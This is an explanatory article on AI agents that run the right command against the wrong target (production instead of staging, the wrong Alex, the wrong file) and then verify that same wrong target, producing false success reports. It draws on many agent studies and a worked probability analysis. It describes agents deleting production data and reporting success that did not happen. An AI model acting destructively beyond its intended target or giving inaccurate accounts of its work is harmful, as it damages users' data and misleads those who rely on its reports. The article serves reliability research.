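# When an AI agent acts on the wrong object and then checks the same wrong object

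## What the error is and what it is not

AI agents are language models that software connects to tools, so they can run commands, edit files, send messages and change records. An agent sometimes carries out the right kind of action on the wrong object. For example, it might clear the production database instead of the staging one, or update the record of a different customer with the same name. Agents usually check their work before they report it as finished. If the agent checks the same wrong object, it finds the change, the check passes, and it reports success even though it never changed the intended object.

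Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete a test table, `orders_test`, from the company's staging database, the copy where the team tests changes. The agent connects using an address from a settings file, but that address points to production, the database that real customers use. The agent runs `DROP TABLE orders_test`. Production also has a table with that name, so the server deletes it and returns no error. The agent then lists the tables over the same connection, finds no `orders_test`, and reports that the test table is gone from staging, where it still exists.

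Only the address was wrong. The command was correct, the server executed it, and the list of tables was accurate, so the only false word in the final report is "staging".

An experiment in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) produced a close match to this error. Small open-weight language models carried out maintenance tasks on nine database systems. On one of them, the key-value store Valkey, production data was in database 0, where every new connection starts, and staging data was in database 1. The agent had a note explaining this. In 23 trials, an agent that was supposed to clean up or reset staging emptied production because it sent the command that empties the current database without first switching to database 1. In 24 of 72 trials of a narrower task, deleting certain staging customers, the agent deleted production customers instead.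 The layout was a large part of the cause. On the SQL systems, the session did not open inside the production data, and Kaya and colleagues note that the same slip would have failed there. The experiment mainly scored data loss, dangerous attempts, refusals and the accuracy of final reports, so these counts show how often agents acted on the wrong target, not whether they then checked it. After the database-emptying command, a check on the same connection would have returned zero keys, the result the agent would expect if it had emptied staging.

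### The basic terms

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that builds the model's input, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. A tool call is one request from the model to the harness, such as "run this command" or "send this message", with the details the tool needs.

An environment is one complete copy of a system with its own data. Programmers try out changes in development, test releases in staging, and serve users from production. Teams deliberately keep staging close to production, so a table name that works in one often works in the other. An agent may have much more access to one environment than to another. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent with a developer's full access in development but only partial access to production. Some of that production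 access was through `kubectl`, a command-line program for managing clusters of servers, with an environment setting that someone had to switch by hand.

Such a setting is ambient context, which is anything that silently supplies the object a command acts on, such as the current folder, the logged-in account, or the connection string in the staging example. Ambient context can override what an agent reads in its own files. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) used an environment variable to override the database configuration packaged with an application. The application built successfully, and the conflict appeared only at launch.

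An identifier is a name, number, path or address that a system uses to pick out an object. Many identifiers are unique only within some boundary. `orders_test` refers to one table in staging and a different one in production, and the command in the example does not specify the environment. The same weakness appears inside agent software. *Agent Mesh* (2026) lists a graph in which a single node name covered two physically distinct service databases, one of five failures it traces to identities that did not distinguish one object from another.

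Resolution is the step that turns a description ("the staging database", "Alex", "the launch document") into one particular object. Sometimes the model does this explicitly, by searching a directory and choosing an entry. In the staging example, the settings file determined the object, and the agent's record of its work may not show that a choice was made.

The intended object is the host, environment, account, file or record that the person meant. The target is the object that a tool call actually reaches. A check is any step an agent takes to find out whether an earlier action had its effect, such as a query, a test run or a screenshot. A check is usually itself a tool call, so it has its own target.

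### Three conditions

Write *o* for the intended object, *a* for the action's target and *c* for the check's target. The error occurs when all of the following hold:

1. The action reaches something other than the intended object (*a* ≠ *o*).
2. The check reaches the same thing as the action (*c* = *a*).
3. The property that the check tests is true of *c*, so the check passes.

An action on the wrong target is a wrong-referent error, whatever happens afterwards. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, call it "entity binding failure" and define it as applying the correct tool to the wrong entity. They ran five models on 60 constructed office tasks, with six methods of organising the agent's tool use. No run chose a wrong tool, but under the four methods that required the agent to act, 24.0 to 26.0% of runs acted on the wrong person, document,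 event or record. An evaluation that scores only tool choice can therefore give a perfect score to an agent that misses its target a quarter of the time. The figures do not estimate how often deployed agents do this, because the agents in these runs could not ask for clarification and some tasks were deliberately ambiguous. The experiment did not include a check after the action.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) uses a related term, "silent failure", for an action that takes effect on the wrong target and raises no signal. The term does not specify whether the agent then checked the result, or what it checked.

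Whether a target is wrong depends on the request, not on how dangerous the command looks. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) reports that two coding agents issued `DROP TABLE` commands against production systems during debugging. In both cases the table was a scratch table that the developer had recently made and meant to rebuild, and a review found the actions authorised and benign. The command and the kind of environment match the staging example, but here the target was the intended object, so someone who saw only the commands could not tell the two situations apart.

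The wrong target may even be something the agent has just made. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, models that should have updated an existing incident record searched for it with the wrong identifier format, found nothing, and created a fresh record instead. Reading that new record back would presumably show the values the agent had just entered. (One could also file this under wrong tool, since the agent created where it should have updated. The benchmark's analysis counts it as acting on the wrong object.)

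When the action and the check share a target, it is usually because the agent reused a connection, a path or a record number. A check that takes its target from the action in this way is a same-target check. The agent can also work out the target a second time, without reusing anything, and arrive at the same wrong one. How likely that is has to be measured.

The check can pass even if the action changed nothing. Suppose production had no table called `orders_test`, and the agent used the common variant `DROP TABLE IF EXISTS`, which succeeds whether or not the table exists. The list of tables would lack `orders_test`, as it did before, so the check would pass. Production would be unharmed, but the report about staging would be just as false. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, aims to prevent a related error, in which an agent claims success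 based on a state that already held. It requires visible evidence of the change itself.

All these cases end in false confirmation, in which a check passes even though the agent did not change the intended object as asked. The three conditions describe only one of its causes.

### Where the action and the check can land

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's checks by whether the work was correct and whether the check reported an error. The four categories are correct passes, missed errors, detected errors and false alarms. A wrong cleanup of production and an ordinary bug in the right file would both count as missed errors. To tell them apart, one has to ask which object each step reached. The table does this for the staging example, assuming that every database held a table called `orders_test` at the start.

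| Action's target | Check's target | What the check returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | Staging | Table gone | Correct pass |
| Production | Production | Table gone | False confirmation |
| Production | Staging | Table still there | The error is exposed |
| Staging | Production | Table still there | False alarm, perhaps followed by a harmful repair |
| Production | A developer's local copy | Table still there | An alarm, but one that carries no information about staging |

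When both steps land on production, the agent reads the same answer as when both land on staging.

If an agent deletes a table from production but then checks staging, it will find the table still there and have to work out why. It could easily conclude that the deletion failed and run it again. The second attempt, also on production, returns an error because the table no longer exists there, while staging still lists it. The most likely explanation is then that the deletion and the check reached different databases.

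A false alarm can also lead to damage. An agent might delete `orders_test` from staging, as the developer wanted, then check production by mistake and find the table still there. If it then deletes the table from production, the faulty check has led to damage that the original action did not cause. The agent's final report that the table is gone from staging would still be true.

When an agent acts on one wrong object and checks a different wrong one, the result depends on what the second object contains. The local copy in the table still has its `orders_test`, so the agent gets a warning by luck. If the copy had never had one, the check would have passed. Similarly, Althoubi points out that a software test passes if it does not cover the region that a misplaced edit corrupted.

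### Four errors that resemble it

Choosing the wrong tool is a mistake about the operation. An agent that deletes a meeting it should have rescheduled has found the right meeting but done the wrong thing to it. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) lists this separately among agent failures. Checking the same calendar slot again would reveal the mistake, because the meeting would be missing.

Some agents run no check at all. Wang and colleagues describe one in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never checked whether the message had reached Alex. This omission seems to be rare on command-line tasks. Luo and colleagues studied ten agents and found that they attempted some verification in 99.53% of the runs in which they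 had produced a complete solution. Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct. The problem on these tasks is that the checks often pass incorrect solutions, though the figures do not show how many of those cases involved a wrong target.

An agent can also read stale data about the right object. For example, it might delete the table in staging, as asked, and then check a list of staging tables saved an hour earlier. Fetching the list again solves that problem, whereas a fresh list from production would be accurate but wouldn't show whether the staging table was gone. Bad data can also mislead several checks at once if they all draw on one source. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes supposedly separate safeguards fail together. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) builds a benchmark around such shared source failures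 and distinguishes repeated checks on the same evidence from checks that obtain evidence elsewhere. When an agent deletes a table in production instead of staging and then checks production, the shared fault is the address used for both steps.

A check may also examine the right object but test too weak a property of it. One task in *When Successful Strategies Fail* was to build a login service as an executable file. One run checked the right file but confirmed only that it existed. Another run of the same model launched the file, read the startup error and repaired the configuration.

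*VerifierBench* (2026) documents a subtler version, which it calls "confirmatory self-testing". Agents wrote programs to grade other solutions, and some of these graders imposed restrictions that the task did not justify. In eight of the sixteen cases examined, the agents had tried their grader only on solutions that the restriction already allowed, so more tests of that kind would not have exposed the problem. This is the closest case to the staging example, because the test relies on an assumption made in the work it is testing. But the assumption in *VerifierBench* is about what counts as a valid solution, and the agents could have challenged it by trying the grader on a solution outside the restriction. In the staging example, the agent is wrong about which database it is connected to, and testing the deletion more thoroughly would not reveal that. It could confirm that the table, its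 indexes and its rows are all gone without discovering that it had deleted them from production.

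## How an agent settles on the wrong object

To act on an object, an agent picks one that fits the request and writes its identifier into a tool call, and the system then looks up that identifier under the current settings. An agent can go wrong at each of these three steps, and the remedies differ. Asking the user which Alex she means will settle an ambiguous name, but it won't help an agent that edits the right file at an outdated line number.

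### A description that fits several objects

Suppose a user writes "email Alex about the launch", and the company directory lists Alex Chen on the launch team and Alex Kumar in customer success. The agent calls `send_email(to="alex.kumar@example.com")`. The call is valid and the message goes out, but the log of the call doesn't include Alex Chen.

In their office-task experiment, Suresh Babu and Indukuri score each action twice to separate acting on the wrong object from choosing the wrong tool. Here *t* is the tool the agent used and *r* is the tool the task required. As before, *a* is the action's target and *o* is the intended object.

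- Tool correctness is 1 if *t* = *r*, and 0 otherwise.
- Entity correctness is 1 if *a* = *o*, and 0 otherwise.

An entity binding failure scores 1 for the tool and 0 for the entity. When a request mentions several objects, as in "send Alex the latest launch document", one wrong object makes the action a failure. Some requests do not identify a unique object, such as "delete the old launch plan" when a folder holds several old launch plans. Suresh Babu and Indukuri count every action on such tasks as wrong, because the agent can only guess.

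The 60 tasks cover email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. In each task, the agent receives a request, the available tools and a simulated environment whose objects have details such as owner, date and version. The five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, two Claude models and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted every task under each of the six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

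Four methods required the agent to act. In the simplest, the agent went straight from the request to a tool call. Two others first narrowed the list of tools, one to those relevant to the request and the other to those needed next in the current state. The fourth gave the agent a list of candidate objects. The remaining two methods let the agent ask instead of acting. The table gives the results as percentages of the 300 runs. "Safe success" counts correct actions plus runs in which the agent declined to act on a task with no unique answer.

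| Method | Correct action | Wrong object | No action | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tool call | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 |
| Tools filtered by relevance | 75.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 | 75.7 |
| Tools filtered by current state | 74.3 | 25.7 | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| List of candidate objects | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 |
| Confidence gate | 31.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 40.0 |
| Gate with state filter and recorded evidence | 26.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 34.3 |

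Filtering the tools barely helped, which makes sense because no agent had chosen a wrong tool. The list of candidates made no difference. Agents using the direct method already received the environment with all its objects, and an agent can't work out from a list of two Alexes which one to write to.

Most of the errors came from two types of task. With direct tool calls, agents acted on the wrong object in every run of the truly ambiguous tasks and of the temporal tasks, where the right object depends on a date, a version or one instance of a recurring event. The error rate was 20% both when people or objects shared a name and when the same name appeared in several systems. It was zero for document versions, similar customer accounts and near-duplicate records. The reported percentages are possible only if there were eight temporal tasks and five truly ambiguous ones. Those 13 tasks account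 for 65 of the 78 wrong actions made with direct tool calls. On the other 47 tasks, the error rate was 5.5%.

The overall error rate of about a quarter depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The scoring rule counts any action on a truly ambiguous task as wrong, so an agent that has to act gets a 100% error rate on those tasks. Without them, the direct method's error rate falls from 26.0% to 19.3%.

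The temporal tasks are harder to interpret. In a typical failure, the model rescheduled an internal launch-sync meeting instead of the launch event the user meant. All five models got all eight tasks wrong, although choosing at random between two events would have been right half the time. The models may be bad at using dates, the decoys may have matched the wording of the request better than the intended events, or some of the intended answers may be debatable. Suresh Babu and Indukuri concede that annotators can disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on. Eight tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right. Whatever the cause, if five different models all make the same kind of wrong choice, asking a model to pick again from the same information is unlikely to help much.

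Other evidence supports caution about reading much into the zero for near-duplicates. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents questions about a simulated company, two of which required picking one record from several that looked alike. In one, a customer had received three renewal offers, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. In the other, the company's issue tracker held both an abandoned roadmap project and the live one. The agents answered these two questions correctly in 1 of 72 runs. The agents built on the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made fewer tool calls on these two questions than on any of the other six and never declined to answer.

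These agents could only read data, so choosing the wrong record changed nothing, but an agent that can change data also has to choose a record first. A third question asked which of two conflicting deal amounts the company relied on. One of the records had a field naming the system of record, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six of its runs. The similarity of the records may therefore matter less than whether a field in one of them identifies the authoritative record.

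### Acting only when one candidate stands out

The confidence gate that Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested sits between the choice of tool and the call. It first works out which objects the tool needs. An email needs a recipient, for example, while an attachment is optional. For each object mentioned in the request, the agent collects the plausible candidates and gives each a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well it fits. Let *e₁* be the best candidate and *e₂* the runner-up. The call goes ahead only if both of these hold:

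- *s*(*e₁*) > *τ*, a minimum confidence
- *s*(*e₁*) − *s*(*e₂*) > *δ*, a minimum margin over the runner-up

Suppose the minimum confidence *τ* is 0.80 and the minimum margin *δ* between the top two candidates is 0.15. If Alex Chen scores 0.90 and Alex Kumar scores 0.85, Chen meets the minimum confidence but the margin is too small, so the agent asks the user which of the two they mean. If Kumar scores 0.40 instead, the agent sends the message to Chen. If the directory has only one Alex, who scores 0.55, the agent asks the user because the match is too weak. In the stricter version of the gate, the agent must also record the evidence for its choice, such as an email address, an owner or a date.

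The numbers in this example are illustrative. The experiment used structured prompts to have the model compare the candidates, with no calibrated score. The formula describes the rule the prompts were meant to produce.

Both versions eliminated wrong-object actions, but they also prevented many correct ones. Compared with direct tool calls, the basic gate prevented 78 wrong actions and 127 of 222 correct ones. It withheld action in 205 runs, only 25 of which involved a task with no unique answer. Even counting those 25 as successes, its safe success rate was 40.0%, compared with 74.0% for direct tool calls.

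Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gate never asked an unnecessary question, but their measure covers only tasks with one plausible candidate. At least 75 of the 205 refusals must have come from tasks with several document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicate records. The direct method made no mistakes on any of these tasks.

Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong action does. If refusals do no harm, the gate is better than the direct method once a wrong action does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct action does good (127 divided by 78). If each refusal also wastes a fifth of the value of a correct action, the threshold rises to about 2.2. The harm from deleting the wrong customer's records is far above either threshold, while the harm from opening the wrong document may well be below both. This suggests applying the gate to deletions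 and outgoing messages but not to reading, though the experiment did not test such a split.

The comparison also doesn't test an agent that could ask a question but had no gate, because the four other methods had to act. Such an agent might have avoided many of the 78 errors while keeping more of the correct actions. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that different prompts could make their baselines safer. Each task involved a single decision in a much tidier environment than a real company's. An agent in a longer job might look up the missing detail itself instead of guessing or asking.

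A gate of this kind can also fail when the right candidate is missing, whatever the values of *τ* and *δ*, because it measures how far one candidate stands out from the others the agent found. If the Alex that the user means is a contractor who isn't in the directory, the one Alex on the staff may score high and have no competitor. Both conditions are then satisfied, and the message goes to the wrong person.

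### The right identifier, lost on the way into the call

An agent can find the right object and still submit a different one. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, describe such a case from a benchmark of 656 simulated tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, had to submit the filtered bibliography for a literature review. A lookup returned `cites_filtered_v3` as the citation set and `rev_cutoff_61` as the review. The agent then made this call:

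`bibliography_submit(citation_set_id="cset_filtered_61", review_id="rev_cutoff_61")`

The agent's call named the right review but the wrong citation set, `cset_filtered_61`, and the simulator blocked it. The agent had gathered all the evidence the task required, so a lack of information does not explain the error. The wrong name looks like a blend of the two correct identifiers, since it ends in the review's number. But the published excerpt omits three of the five lookups, and one of those may have contained the name. The call would have succeeded in a system that had a citation set with that name and no rule against submitting it.

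In another task, the same model and harness turned on diagnostic logging for a service called `admin-api` and then had to create a follow-up task to validate the change. The agent correctly passed on the revision number from the first action, but it entered the change request number, `CHG-DIAG-013`, in the `reference_id` field, where the benchmark expected `admin-api`. The simulator rejected this call too. A field called `reference_id` could plausibly hold either value, and a name like `service_name` would probably have made this mistake less likely.

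The overall results suggest that such slips are uncommon on this benchmark. The ten combinations of model and harness completed between 37.7% and 67.2% of all tasks, but many of the failures came at an earlier stage. On tasks that called for a single action, the agent acted before finishing the required investigation in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where it attempted the action. When it finished investigating first, it succeeded 93.2% to 100% of the time in nine combinations and 83.3% of the time in the tenth. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the figure was 97.2%. The remaining 2.8% includes every kind of failure, so swapped identifiers account for at most 2.8% of those runs. But small rates add up over a long job. If an agent makes one slip per hundred calls on average and slips are independent, a job of fifty calls has about a 40% chance of containing at least one.

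Lin and colleagues also asked agents to judge actions proposed by others. Three combinations, using DeepSeek and GLM models, each saw 24 proposals with an invalid argument and rejected them all. The bibliography case involved a different model, and the agents in this test had complete evidence. Still, the result suggests that an agent can often recognise an invalid argument when asked directly.

There is little evidence that near-identical names lead agents to choose the wrong object. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models answered questions about long texts with misleading passages mixed in. Names that closely resembled the one in question caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy. The only clear drop, of 11.1 percentage points for a Claude model, came from passages that shared a format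 with the relevant one. The test involved answering questions, not making tool calls, and around a third of the Claude calls at that text length returned errors, so it doesn't rule out confusion between similar names.

An agent can also settle on the wrong object while recovering from a crash, because if it rewrites its code halfway through a task, it has to fill in the identifiers again. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs in which a block of code had failed after some of its changes had already taken effect. They confirmed 145 such cases in a sample of 200 candidates and found 30 harmful recoveries. Two thirds of these repeated something the agent had already done. The others deleted user data or made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product. A filter that recognised repeated calls by their content would have matched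 every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, but in none of those with a wrong first-time change, because that change had no earlier call to match.

### Settings left over from an earlier step

Many commands do not name their full target, and ambient context supplies the rest:

- `git commit -am "Fix typo"` commits to whichever branch is currently checked out.
- `kubectl delete deployment web` acts on the currently selected cluster.
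- `aws dynamodb delete-table --table-name sessions` acts on the cloud account whose credentials are active.

Suppose an agent runs `kubectl config use-context production` to read an error log. An hour later it has to remove the `web` service from staging and runs the delete command above. Before the switch, that command would have removed `web` from staging, as the user asked, but now it removes `web` from production.

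This error is easy to commit because settings last for different lengths of time. `kubectl` saves the selected context to a configuration file, so the selection remains after the terminal closes. An account selected with `export AWS_PROFILE=production` stays selected only for that shell session. How long a change of folder lasts depends on the harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of a tool that runs each command in a new shell, starting in the project's top folder unless the agent specifies another.

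When a tool starts every call in the project's top folder, an agent might run `cd packages/api` in one call and `npm version patch` in the next, intending to raise the version number of the `api` package. The second command would raise the version number of the whole project instead. In a harness that keeps one terminal open, the same two calls would change the right package, but a forgotten `cd` from twenty steps earlier would also still apply. An agent that has learned to work in one harness can therefore act on the wrong object in another.

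A failed attempt to change a setting has the same effect as forgetting to change it. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents on the command line, follows a GPT-5 agent that had to build a website inside an existing Git repository. The agent searched for the repository and tried to enter it with these commands:

`REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"`

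The commands produced no output, and the agent carried on as if it were inside the repository, but it was still in `/app`. When the search finds nothing, `dirname` turns the empty result into `.`, the current folder, and `cd .` succeeds without going anywhere. The agent wrote every page of the site in `/app`, over 16 steps with no error. The mistake came to light only when `git add -A` failed because the folder was not a Git repository. If `/app` had been a different repository, that command would have worked too.

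Ambient context can also be wrong before the agent does anything. On the Valkey server that Kaya and colleagues used, for example, every connection opened in the production data.

### An identifier that covers more than the agent assumes

An agent can connect to the right system, use the right name and still change something the user did not mean it to change. Suppose it has to replace the password of the `reporting` account in a PostgreSQL staging database. It connects to staging and runs `ALTER ROLE reporting PASSWORD '...'`. PostgreSQL accounts belong to the whole server, not to a single database. If staging and production share a server, production reporting jobs that still use the old password can no longer log in.

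The staging password did change here, so a test login to staging would succeed and the agent's report would be true but incomplete. The error is that the target included more than the intended object. The agent could find the damage only by checking something outside staging, which it has no obvious reason to do.

A name can also belong to several objects, leaving the software to pick one. This happens with host names when someone invents a company for an exercise and a real company turns out to own the name. It happens all the time in source code. A Python file can legitimately define one function called `validate` for orders and then another for invoices. If an agent asks a tool to "replace the function `validate`" and the tool takes the first match, it will edit the order function even when the agent meant the one for invoices.

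Althoubi measured how often this happens with 640 edits to 224 real Python files. He decided the correct result of each edit before applying it, so he could tell when an edit landed in the wrong place. Edits that identified their target by function name hit a different function of the same name 12.7% of the time. This happened because the name was not unique, even though nothing else in the files had changed and the instruction was not out of date. The edits were synthetic, so the figure reflects how often names repeat in this sample, not how often coding agents make the mistake. Including the class in the name, as in `Invoice.validate`, would separate the two functions in the example.

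### A position that has moved

Line numbers identify text by its position, so a change further up the file can make them wrong. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 10 to 12, but first adds an import statement at the top. The old lines 10 to 12 are now lines 11 to 13. When the agent replaces lines 10 to 12, it overwrites the old line 9, which it meant to keep, and leaves the old line 12, which it meant to remove. If it then reads lines 10 to 12 to check, it finds the text it just wrote.

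In Althoubi's experiment, line-number edits corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line, and none of the edits succeeded. Another 55 edits to `requests`, a popular Python library, had a 100% corruption rate. These figures only measure the damage after a shift has occurred. Estimating how often shifts occur would require following agents through real tasks. Althoubi looked at only nine edits written by an actual model, and all were valid.

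An agent's memory of a file does not update when the file changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) demonstrates this with an online shop that offers free shipping on orders above a threshold. The agent read a configuration file that set the threshold at 100, and someone then lowered it to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent answered no, because the old reading was still in its conversation. Here the agent had an outdated value from the right file, but a remembered line number, spreadsheet row or button position can also go stale, and the agent then acts on a different object.

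One remedy is for the agent to quote the passage it wants to replace, so that the tool can find it even if it has moved. Althoubi found that exact search-and-replace edits never landed in the wrong place when the tool rejected ambiguous matches, but only 17.6% of them succeeded after he had shifted or reindented the code. Tolerating small differences raised the success rate to 97.7%, with 2.3% of edits going to the wrong place. When one edit had to change several separate passages, the tolerant method went wrong 39.3% of the time, because each quoted passage was shorter and easier to confuse with another.

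To limit this, Althoubi built an editing tool called Robust-Apply, which uses nearly the same rule as the confidence gate but relies on text similarity instead of a model's reported confidence. Unless exactly one passage matches the quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing, the best match must be at least 90% similar and beat the second-best by at least 20 percentage points. In 8,320 trials, the tool misplaced one edit without reporting an error. Like the confidence gate, it also left more work undone, completing 51% of the disturbed edits to single passages, against 98% for tolerant matching on its own.

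Robust-Apply also doesn't protect against editing the wrong file. Projects often keep near-identical settings in files such as `config/staging.yaml` and `config/production.yaml`. If an agent opens the production file by mistake and quotes a passage from it exactly, Robust-Apply will make the edit because the passage is in that file.

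## Why the check passes

To check its work, an agent has to specify where to look, and the easiest way is to reuse whatever it used to locate the object the first time. This is usually right, since an agent that has just edited a file should check that file. But if the location was wrong, the agent will check the same wrong object.

### How the check ends up on the same object

Often both steps read the same variable. An agent cleaning up the staging database might run these two commands, the second of which lists the tables:

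- `psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DROP TABLE orders_test"`
- `psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "\dt"`

If `DATABASE_URL` contains production's address, both commands go to production. Neither line shows a host name, so a colleague who reads the script can't spot the mistake either.

Ambient context can carry over in the same way. After `kubectl delete deployment web`, an agent would naturally run `kubectl get deployments`, which lists the deployments on the currently selected cluster. Running the check in a new terminal would query the same cluster, because the `kubectl` selection persists across terminals.

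Many tools return an identifier for the object they create or change. Suppose a user asks for a support ticket for Acme Ltd, and the agent opens one for Acme Inc by mistake. The system returns ticket number 8841, and the agent fetches that ticket and finds the title, priority and description it wrote. The check passes because the number leads to the ticket the agent created, whichever customer the user meant. The ticket may display "Acme Inc", but the agent chose that account and has no reason to question the name.

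Repeating a search can return the same wrong object, even though it looks more like a fresh start. An agent that emailed Alex Kumar instead of Alex Chen might search the directory for "Alex" again and take the top result. If the directory hasn't changed, the search returns the same people in the same order, with Alex Kumar at the top. The repeat rate, the chance that a second resolution selects the same wrong object, is then close to 100%.

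In a long job, a note can carry the same error into both the action and the check. Early on, the agent misreads a settings file and writes "staging database: 10.0.3.7" in its notes. To save space, the harness later removes the early conversation, including the file contents that would show the address was wrong. Fifty steps later, the agent reads the address from its notes and uses it for both the deletion and the check. If it passes the note to a second agent and asks for an independent review, the second agent also connects to 10.0.3.7.

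A reviewer who sees only the log has a similar problem. Althoubi observes that a reviewing model may miss a subtly wrong edit and that people can't audit every action of a fast agent. When the edit itself is flawless but made to the wrong file, the log may contain no sign of the error for a model or a person to notice.

### When the tool creates the object, or the change was already there

Some tools create a missing object instead of reporting an error. Suppose a developer asks an agent to raise the upload limit for the `api` package, whose settings are in `packages/api/.env`. The agent is in the project's top folder, which has no `.env` file, and runs `echo "MAX_UPLOAD=50M" >> .env`. The shell creates the file. The agent then runs `grep MAX_UPLOAD .env`, which prints the new line, and reports that it has raised the limit, but the `api` package never reads that file.

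A command that required an existing file would have failed here, and the agent would have had a reason to look at its current folder. The mistake can go unnoticed with databases for the same reason. By default, SQLite creates an empty database when a program opens a path that doesn't exist, and MongoDB creates a collection when a program first inserts data into it. An agent that mistypes a collection's name can insert a record, read it back and find it intact.

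The check can also pass because the wrong object already had the requested property. For example, an agent asked to turn on nightly backups for staging might send the command to production, where backups have been on for years, and then read the setting there. If the agent had read the setting before sending the command, it would already have seen "on", which is unexpected for a server that needs backups turned on.

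Even when an agent checks the right thing, the check can pass by coincidence. An agent fixing a slow website might restart the wrong server just as a burst of traffic ends. The site speeds up, and the agent concludes that the restart worked.

The Kegworth air crash of 8 January 1989 followed this pattern. A fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, causing shuddering and a smell of burning, and the crew throttled back the right engine, which was working normally. The shuddering stopped within a second or two. Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, concludes that this was most probably because the crew had disconnected the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power automatically, which allowed the damaged engine to settle at a slightly lower speed. The improvement convinced both pilots that they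 had found the faulty engine, and they shut the right one down about two minutes after the vibration began. The vibration indicator for the left engine stayed at its maximum for about three minutes, but neither pilot noticed it. The left engine lost power on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died. Trimble considers it reasonable to throttle back each engine in turn when the instruments do not clearly show which one is faulty. The crew stopped after one engine because the symptoms had eased, and he concludes that the accident would probably not have happened if the left engine had kept surging.

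### What a pass is worth

Let *w* be the chance that an action reached the wrong target, before any check. Let *p* be the chance that a same-target check passes. In the staging example, *p* is the same whether the agent was right or wrong, because the table is gone from whichever database it dropped the table from. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a wrong target after a pass:

*wp* / (*wp* + (1 − *w*)*p*) = *w*

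The *p* cancels, so the pass leaves the chance of a wrong target exactly where it was.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and *w* is 5%, so it acts on the wrong object in 50 of them. If the check passes 98% of the time, it passes in 49 of those 50 tasks and in 931 of the other 950. That makes 49 wrong targets among 980 passes, which is still 5%. Repeating the check doesn't change the proportion. The passes are still useful evidence that the command took effect somewhere.

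Now suppose the agent works out the target a second time from the original request, and the check passes only if it arrives at the same object. Two rates matter:

- *c*, the repeat rate, is the chance that the second resolution lands on the same wrong object, given that the first was wrong.
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, is the chance that the second resolution lands on a different object, given that the first was right.

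The chance of a wrong target after a pass is then:

*wc* / (*wc* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*))

The table applies this to the same 1,000 tasks, with *w* = 5% and *f* = 2%.

| | *c* = 20% | *c* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets that pass (of 50) | 10 | 45 |
| Right targets that pass (of 950) | 931 | 931 |
| Chance of a wrong target after a pass | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Wrong targets that raise an alarm | 40 | 5 |
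| Right targets that raise an alarm | 19 | 19 |

At a repeat rate of 20%, the second resolution removes most of the risk, and about two thirds of the alarms are real. At 90%, it barely reduces the risk, and about four in five alarms are false. A user who gets that many false alarms may well start to dismiss them.

The repeat rate affects how informative a pass is far more than the false-alarm rate does. Eliminating false alarms would lower the 4.6% only to 4.5%. To make a pass more informative, the agent has to lower *c*, for example by starting from different evidence. At *c* = 98%, wrong targets would pass as often as right ones, and the second resolution would be no more informative than a same-target check.

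These figures use illustrative values of *w*, *c* and *f*, though 5% is close to the 5.5% error rate in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's office tasks, excluding the temporal and truly ambiguous ones. The formula assumes that each request has one intended object and that the agent compares the two targets directly. If the agent only checks whether the table is gone, it could find no such table in the second object and pass the check even though the two targets differ. The formula also assumes that a disagreement raises an alarm, because an agent that notices two different addresses and trusts the first gains nothing from the comparison.

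The repeat rate is also an average over tasks, so a third resolution may catch none of the errors that survived the second. Suppose *c* = 20% because the agent relies on a false note in a fifth of the wrong cases and always repeats its mistake, while in the rest it never does. Of 50 wrong targets, 10 survive the second resolution and the same 10 survive the third, so the chance of a wrong target after two agreeing resolutions is still about 1.1%. If every wrong target instead had a 20% chance of surviving each resolution, only 2 would survive the third, and the chance would be about 0.2%.

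### When it helps to check the same object

A same-target check does provide evidence about the target if it is less likely to pass on the wrong object than on the right one. An object's contents can show which object it is. If a developer calls `orders_test` a small scratch table and the database reports 1.4 million rows, the agent is probably looking at the wrong table. The same goes for a "staging" table whose latest order arrived two minutes ago, or a "personal draft" that belongs to someone else.

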